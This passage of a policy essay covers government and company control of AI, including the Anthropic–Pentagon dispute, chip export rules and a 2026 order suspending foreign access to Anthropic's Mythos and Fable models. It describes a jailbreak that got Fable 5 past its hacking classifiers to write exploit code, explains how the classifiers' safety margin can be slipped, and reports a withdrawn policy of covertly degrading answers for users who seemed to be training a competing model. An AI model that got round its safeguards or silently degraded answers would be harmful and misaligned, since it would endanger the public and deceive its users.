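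NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence had hidden it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. From there it spread through company networks across the world and made their data unreadable. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug maker Merck about $870 million. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

It would be unfair to blame the NSA for all of this. The flaw was in Microsoft's code, and Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before WannaCry struck. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so it would have done damage without EternalBlue. The NSA has said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. Still, users would have had years instead of weeks to protect themselves if the agency had disclosed this flaw earlier, and the people harmed had no say in the decision to keep it secret.

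The NOBUS assumption had probably failed before the leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of related NSA tools since March 2016, perhaps after capturing them in an attack on Chinese targets. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the loss of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. Software theft can be harder to detect than missile theft, because a thief can copy the software and leave the original in place. The same is true of a trained AI model.

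### How long outside checks took

Few of the people these agencies watched could challenge them while the surveillance was secret. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a case brought by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Four months later Snowden leaked documents that provided the kind of proof such plaintiffs had lacked. The table lists the main checks that eventually worked.

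| Check | Result | Time since the practice began | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists with leaked CIA and BND histories, February 2020 | Revealed who owned Crypto AG | Almost 50 years | |
| Snowden and journalists, June 2013 | Documented the NSA's bulk collection of phone records | Almost 12 years | |
| US federal appeals court, May 2015 | Ruled that collection illegal; Congress ended it that year | Over 13 years | 23 months |
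| German Constitutional Court, May 2020 | Gave foreigners abroad rights against German surveillance | Decades | Almost 7 years |
| European Court of Human Rights, May 2021 | Found that Britain's bulk interception had violated privacy and press freedom | About 20 years | Almost 8 years |

The German ruling matters most for outsiders. Foreign journalists and Reporters Without Borders had challenged a law on the BND's surveillance abroad. The judges held that the German constitution's protection of private communications and the press binds the German state wherever it acts, so foreigners outside Germany can rely on it. They did not forbid the surveillance. Parliament rewrote the law, and since 2022 an independent council has reviewed the BND's foreign interception.

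The European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required independent approval at the outset and supervision throughout. Britain had already replaced the law being challenged by the time the court ruled. In 2023 the court added that people living abroad could also complain about interception in Britain.

No American court gave foreigners abroad comparable rights. Washington made them some concessions, mainly because the European Union had leverage. In 2015 and 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down arrangements under which companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. The companies needed that data, and in 2022 President Biden set up a body to review Europeans' complaints. A country with a smaller market would probably not have got as much.

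### A supplier says no: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the company that had built the technology tried to restrain the government's use of it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the department did with Claude and had no technical means of stopping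 it.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to handle. The second point fits the NSA's history. An agency holding millions of messages used to need people to read them, and AI removes that limit.

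On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created with foreign saboteurs in mind, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

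The Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted by WFMD). If that is so, the dispute was mainly about who may set the limits. Hegseth said the president and the American people should decide, not "unelected tech executives". Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product.

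This argument has some force, because voters can replace a president but not Amodei. But the government also called its bulk collection of phone records lawful, relying on a secret interpretation of the law that an appeals court rejected once it could review it. Anthropic's limit on surveillance also had a gap, because, like American law, it protected Americans but not foreigners.

A supplier's refusal has little effect if the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A refusal would have more effect if there were fewer suppliers, but the government would then have a stronger reason to compel the supplier, as Hegseth had threatened to do with Anthropic. The government also kept some ties to the company. In April the NSA reportedly began to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, two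 months before the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models.

The courts have split over the dispute, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and struck down the designation under one of them. She found that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military was running it. The government's lawyers argued instead that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

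On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, a 2018 procurement statute. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), predicted that it would rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for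 it.

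## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and the firms that gain from tiers of states

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published a regulation that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Known as the AI Diffusion Rule, it remains the fullest attempt to write a two-tier regime for AI into law. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, described it as perhaps the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, but its text shows how limits on countries can give companies advantages. Similar advantages appear in the deals and rules that replaced it.

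### Three groups of countries

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, gave security reasons for the rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites official warnings that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulation, which put the United States and eighteen allies in the top group, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Buyers there faced few restrictions. The bottom group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would normally refuse to license sales to them. Everyone else was in the middle group, about 120 countries according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final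 Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in this group, as were Switzerland, India, Israel and Singapore. The location of a company's ultimate parent also mattered, so a Chinese company could not avoid the ban by opening a French subsidiary.

BIS capped each middle-group country's chip imports for 2025 to 2027 at a total processing performance of 790 million. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, then the standard AI chip, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) estimates that the cap equaled roughly 50,000 H100s. A country could have bought only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each.

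BIS would generally approve sales until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could get up to double the cap, which is one reason the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the rule as leverage for country-to-country deals. Small orders were exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* calculates that any buyer outside the bottom group could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. That would have been plenty for most universities and hospitals.

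The rule also required a licence to export the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient's headquarters were outside the top group. Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. The threshold for closed models would therefore rise as open ones improved, and Chinese firms could have loosened the American rule by publishing strong open-weight models.

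### Approved data-centre operators

Companies that run data centres could apply for a special status, which came in two forms. Approved operators could import chips without a licence for each shipment, and these chips did not count towards the host country's cap.

Universal status was open only to companies with headquarters in the top group. One approval covered data centres everywhere outside the bottom group, and BIS promised to decide on complete applications within thirty days. A company with this status could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

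Companies from the middle group could also get national status, but they needed a separate approval for each country and, generally, an agreement between the host government and Washington. Each company could have the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. It also had to give BIS a list of its customers twice a year, which companies with universal status did not have to do. An Indian or Emirati cloud company would therefore have disclosed its customers to the American government, while Microsoft or Google would not have.

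All approved operators had to pass a yearly outside security audit, vet their staff, report their chips to BIS and remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains. A middle-group company that wanted large numbers of American chips would therefore have had to give up the main alternative supplier.

### A country that wants 100,000 chips

Suppose a middle-group country wanted 100,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The table shows its options under the rule.

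| Route | H100s available | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 | All licensed buyers in the country share the cap |
| Licences after government assurances | Up to 100,000 | The government has to satisfy Washington |
| Small orders | 1,700 per buyer per year | Companies with the same parent count as one buyer |
| Local company with national status | 100,000 by late 2025, 320,000 in 2027 | Agreement between governments; customer lists go to BIS |
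| Foreign company with universal status | 7% of that company's worldwide total | The company decides whether to build there |
| Renting computing power abroad | No fixed limit | No training of closed models above the threshold |

Small orders would not help the country much. Twenty unrelated buyers would each have to order the maximum for three years, and their chips would be spread across twenty places instead of forming one large cluster.

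In practice, the 7% limit made universal status worth most to the largest American companies. To put 100,000 H100s in one middle-group country, a company with that status would need about 1.4 million worldwide, or two companies with 700,000 each could supply half. A French or Japanese cloud company with 50,000 chips could also have universal status, but it could put only 3,500 of them in that country.

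Even with the chips in place, the country's own companies could not have used them freely. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. But an approved operator needed American permission to train a closed model with that much computation in a middle-group country, or to rent computing power to a middle-group company to train one. A local company with ordinary licensed chips could have trained such a model, but BIS claimed authority over the weights because American chips had produced them, so the company would have needed an American licence to send them abroad. Using other companies' frontier models was much easier, since the rule did not restrict access over the internet.

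Rhodium Group inferred that one aim of the rule was to lock other countries into American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) predicted a two-tiered world order in which a small group of countries dominated the rest, though it called the rule very unlikely to work. Both criticisms fit the rule's text, but national status allowed more chips than the talk of caps suggests. In 2027 a local company with that status could have had 320,000 H100s at home, and an American rival would have needed over 4.5 million worldwide to have as many there. The American company's advantage was that it already qualified by nationality, while the local one had to wait for its government to reach an agreement with Washington.

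### Why some likely winners objected

Several American technology companies objected to the rule, even though it may have benefited them. Nvidia called it "misguided" and said it would do nothing for American security. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, said it would shrink the world chip market for American firms by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. Microsoft first said it was confident it could comply, but in February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to keep the security standards and drop the caps, arguing that countries unsure of their supply would turn to China.

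Their interests explain much of this. Nvidia sells chips to local cloud companies as readily as to American ones, so any cap meant fewer customers. Oracle had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, a middle-group country, and would have reached the 7% limit sooner than Microsoft because its fleet was smaller. A company can also lose from a rule that hurts its rivals more. If it has half of a $10 billion foreign market, and a rule raises its share to 60% but shrinks the market to $7 billion, its sales fall from $5 billion to $4.2 billion.

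Anthropic supported the rule, and in April 2025 it asked BIS to tighten the small-order exemption. Anthropic sells access to models, so companies that can't get enough chips to train their own are more likely to become its customers than its competitors. Its position suited its business, as Nvidia's did, though that doesn't make its security argument wrong.

### From one rule to separate deals

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions and trade risks, noted that BIS had agreed with the industry's criticisms.

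The rule remained legally in effect for another eighteen months. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO, Congress's auditor, found that it was still in effect and that BIS's announcement was itself a rule that BIS was legally required to submit to Congress. So an agency press release had changed the terms for about 120 countries. Those countries probably welcomed the change, but another announcement could have made their position worse just as quickly.

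On 15 May 2025, the day the rule would have started to apply, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to announce a giant AI campus with the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate the first large cluster, called Stargate UAE, using Nvidia chips. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, ten times what the rule's cap on ordinary licences would have allowed over three years. American companies building there would control four-fifths of the chips, and G42 would get the rest.

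Approvals came more slowly. Microsoft received licences for its data centres in the Emirates in September 2025. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

In July 2025 Trump also ordered a programme to export complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data, models, security measures and applications, and the government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and finance. The order named no companies, but a package might combine Nvidia chips, an Amazon data centre and an OpenAI model. A country that bought all three together would find it hard to replace any of them.

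The administration has been less consistent about chips sold outside these deals. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for some chip exports to China with case-by-case review, although China was already steering its companies towards domestic chips. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). On 31 May it issued guidance that sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China need a licence. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, saw this as a sign that American firms had been making such sales illicitly, and blamed the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule (FDD (2026)).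 In June the department went further than the rule had and cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models; the rule had covered only model weights, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) finally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new regulation. It has no worldwide caps and no control on weights, and it targets data centres abroad that rent computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to such a data centre if they know it provides these customers with more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H100s).

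The same regulation requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the exporter reports the shipments (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese company needs one, even though the Diffusion Rule would have treated Japan as an ally. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, wrote that the new rules explicitly favour American companies over foreign competitors. Gayed was recommending Nvidia shares at the time, but the regulation's text does contain the exemption. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so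 the regulation may still change.

### Would the firms have won anyway?

National champions are companies that a government favours because it identifies their success with the country's. The Commerce Department's security case for sorting countries into tiers would look weaker if such companies were the main beneficiaries. One test is to imagine an American cloud company that moves its headquarters to Singapore but keeps the same money, staff and chips. Anything it lost by moving would be an advantage that the rules had given it.

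Much of the concentration in AI compute would remain without the Diffusion Rule. The five largest American owners have increased their share of the world total since early 2024, and the rule can't have caused this because nobody enforced it. Capital is a better explanation. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The rule's caps would also have made no difference to a country that could not afford 50,000 H100s.

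But the company would also lose something. Under the Diffusion Rule it would have lost universal status, handed over its customer list and waited for an agreement between governments. Under the November rule it would need licences in five countries where its American rivals need none. When everyone is short of chips, a company can lose its customers if it is delayed by a few months. In the Emirates, most of the reported chip allocation would be closed to it.

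The security argument for this preference is that American officials can audit or prosecute a company in Seattle much more easily than one in Jakarta, so nationality is a rough measure of how far they can trust a buyer. If FDD is right about the illicit sales by American firms, the measure is very rough. An exemption for any company that passed the same audits would serve the security purpose at least as well and remove the advantage of being American. The Diffusion Rule's national status came closer to such an exemption than the present rule does.

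The claim about national champions is partly right. American cloud companies do gain from the tiers, but mostly where licences are the main constraint, and they would have had a lead anyway. Nvidia is as much a national champion as they are, and every cap reduces its sales. Some of the winners are not American. G42, whose chairman is the Emirates' national security adviser, and Humain got chips through their governments' bargaining, which a private start-up in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could not do for itself. The beneficiaries were known, since the regulations set out who was exempt and the companies lobbied in public. Governments have also openly given companies such positions before, as the United States did when it made COMSAT its representative in the satellite organisation Intelsat.

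### A public alternative to a few private labs

In July 2026 the computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objected to the power that a few companies now have, whatever its origin. He argues that centralising access lets a handful of companies decide who may do research at the frontier, though he accepts that it is tempting because AI could help people make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. His example is an Anthropic policy under which a model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

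Konwinski proposes a research commons, a well-funded public alternative where scientists from many institutions would have frontier-scale compute and the best models without joining a private lab. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He compares it to the early internet, whose engineers kept the basic protocols open so that anyone could build on them, and argues that outside researchers would find safety problems that secretive labs miss. He admits that a commons could not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards methods the labs overlook.

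Konwinski has a stake in this. He co-founded Databricks, which sells data and AI software and has released open-weight models, and the AI search company Perplexity. He also founded the Laude Institute, which funds academic research, and a related venture fund that invests in researchers' start-ups. Cheap access to strong models would help Databricks and Perplexity, and a commons that produced good researchers would give the fund more start-ups to invest in. His essay also says the path from discovery to entrepreneurship should stay open. These interests don't make his argument wrong, just as Nvidia's interests didn't invalidate its case against the caps.

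A serious argument for restricting frontier AI to a few accountable firms is that they are easier to supervise than a large research community. The Diffusion Rule relied on this argument. Yearly security audits, vetted staff and regular chip counts are practical for a dozen large operators but not for hundreds of university groups, and every researcher with access to the weights could leak them. The argument seems right to me about theft and careless handling.

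It is much weaker on abuse of power by the firms. Segal notes that the leading labs understand their technology better than the regulators do, and a government that depends on a few suppliers may hesitate to punish them. Independent scientists with good models of their own could at least check what the labs tell officials. A commons could keep weights on guarded computers and admit researchers by application. That would address some of the security worry, but somebody would have to decide whom to admit. Konwinski does not say whether researchers from Brazil or Malaysia could apply. If only Americans could, the commons would spread power among American institutions and leave the tiers of states as they are.

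## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models

The Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips over three years, whereas the Commerce Department restricted finished models with a single letter. On Friday 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the order eighteen days later. Other countries had lost only the use of the models and remained free to build their own, so this exclusion was far milder than the nuclear one. But the order came without warning and applied to France and Canada exactly as it did to China.

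### Who had Mythos before the order

Mythos is Anthropic's line of models with the strongest hacking skills. In early April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations and warned that it was too risky to distribute more widely. Anthropic wanted the programme, called Project Glasswing, to let defenders fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the first partners. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

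On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations, in more than fifteen countries, access to its Mythos model. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them. After weeks of negotiation the company also offered access to the European Union. Before Washington acted, a private company was already deciding which foreign infrastructure operators could use the best tool for finding security flaws in their own systems.

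President Trump signed an executive order on AI security the same day, asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to thirty days before release. The order expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. The administration had reportedly wanted ninety days until companies lobbied against it.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and put Fable 5 on sale to the public. When smaller AI systems called classifiers detect a request to Fable 5 that looks like hacking, they block it and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

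### Eighteen days

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence. He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

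Daily talks followed. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle quickly, since it had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks before. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its foreign staff and to "certain trusted partners" named in an annex. The annex listed more than 100 institutions, all American, including large companies and government agencies (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). On 30 June he lifted the controls altogether.

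| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 American institutions |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American institutions; foreign partners still waiting |

OpenAI got similar treatment without an order. On 26 June it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked it to wait. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just watched what happened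 to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its explanation, which implies that the government can hold back a release without a legal power to do so if companies believe it will find one.

### Why lawyers called the order novel

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something. He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

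Suppose a Canadian engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to find a bug. The model runs in a data centre, and she receives only its answer, not its weights or source code. Under the letter, this exchange was an export of the model to Canada. If she had asked from an office in San Francisco, it would have been a "deemed export", the legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States.

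The department had long taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown also points to a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have that power.

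The department's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough replies can substitute for the model, selling them is a little like exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the export rules already cover a similar case. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version that runs on a computer, yet giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version does not count as a deemed export. It is hard to see why distillation, which takes more work, should count.

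The order's reach was also new. The military-intelligence regulation names particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The firm accepts that models with such hacking skills give the department a factual basis for worrying about Chinese and Russian spies. A worldwide requirement could be defended on practical grounds, since a Chinese agency can open an account through a company in Canada. Lutnick did not make that argument in the letter, and he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served.

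Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued that no export-control category covers models hosted in the cloud (TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*) and that the department had exceeded its authority. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, complained that an agency had shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Legion dropped the case once it regained access, so no judge ruled on these arguments and the department is free to try the same theory again. American courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if the government is likely to repeat what it did, but only if a plaintiff continues the case.

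### Amazon's finding and Anthropic's reply

The department did not publicly explain what danger it saw, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks and from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Other companies also warned the government, according to Semafor. Officials also worried about diversion, where an approved user passes the model on to a hostile one. They thought Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company.

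Anthropic responded to the jailbreak claim on the evening of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and argued that recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would, as a general standard, halt new releases by every developer. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested eight other models more thoroughly and found that all of them could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese firm Moonshot (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). On that evidence, a foreign spy could have got anything the jailbreak provided from a Chinese model.

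Anthropic's explanation of how the bypass could work without being dangerous is plausible, though the company had a strong incentive to play the finding down and ran these tests itself. It sets the classifiers to block many harmless requests along with the harmful ones, as a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past them unlocks tasks inside that margin, such as routine bug-hunting, while the dangerous ones stay blocked. A universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of attacks, is much more serious, and testers had spent thousands of hours without finding one.

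The government had a better argument than the one in Amazon's report, but it supports keeping Fable 5 from the public altogether, not just from foreigners. Because Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, a universal jailbreak would give Mythos's hacking skills to anyone with an account, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find one eventually. An official could reasonably want to act before that happens. But Lutnick's order left Americans free to use Fable 5, and a criminal in Ohio could use a jailbreak as easily as one abroad. Restricting access by nationality makes more sense as a way to prevent diversion, but then it is odd to start with Canada and Japan.

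Anthropic made a modest fix by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Lutnick wrote, without giving details, that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)). According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration says Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. If so, the order may have been meant more to make the company respond than to address the particular jailbreak.

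Amazon had conflicting interests. It had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and it was a Glasswing partner, but it also develops competing models. The shutdown cost Amazon sales and put its investment at risk, which counts against the idea that it was trying to hurt a rival. Still, a company with so many interests in the outcome is a poor sole source for such a decision. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time of the order. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks, which would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Governments will have no agreed threshold for intervening until they adopt such a scale.

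### Who decided and who could object

Lutnick signed the letters, but it is much less clear who else took part in the decision and what they looked at. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent him twelve questions (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who in the administration could restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the 2018 act's procedure for naming an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice. Even the order's wording became public only because Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it four days later.

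Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. Suing would have been hard, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff has to show that the department went beyond its powers altogether or violated the constitution. The export case ended before any judge could ask for a record of the government's reasons. In the separate dispute over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, the government eventually had to produce its reasons, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record "slim".

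The settlement left Lutnick with most of his power. In his letter of 26 June he reserved the right to change the scope of the licence requirement, and to alter the list of approved institutions "at any time". Even after lifting the controls, his department could still withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, an early look at its reports on hackers, and staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this extended work it was already doing, but it made these promises while two of its products were off the market and it was fighting the Pentagon in court. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that developers who negotiate one by one are easy for a government to capture, and that a shared standard would make it easier for them to refuse.

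Power without published criteria is open to abuse even if nobody has abused it yet. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Critics could not tell whether it was. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to say whether the order came from safety concerns or a wish to crush a disliked company. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whose argument Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises, thinks the problem lies in the law, because the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out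 a fair and transparent process. Both sides therefore accept that somebody should have this power, but in June there was no rule about when to use it.

### Allies without the model

Within days, the European Union lost the access that Anthropic had offered it. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 1 July that the EU hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. He added that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to help design such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

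Trump was unapologetic, telling Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe was losing its way entrepreneurially. A few days earlier, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI, so they were helping to supply an industry whose best products they could not use.

The order also cut off people who were making the models safer. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the ban then applied to its British staff as it did to other foreigners. Foreign defenders lost the tool while they still had flaws to repair, and attackers could keep using whatever they had. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes this point about allies and safety institutes, and adds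 that blocking a model just before or after release does nothing to slow the development of the next one. That seems right, and because Anthropic's American employees could keep working with the models, the ban widened the gap between the developer and everyone else during those weeks.

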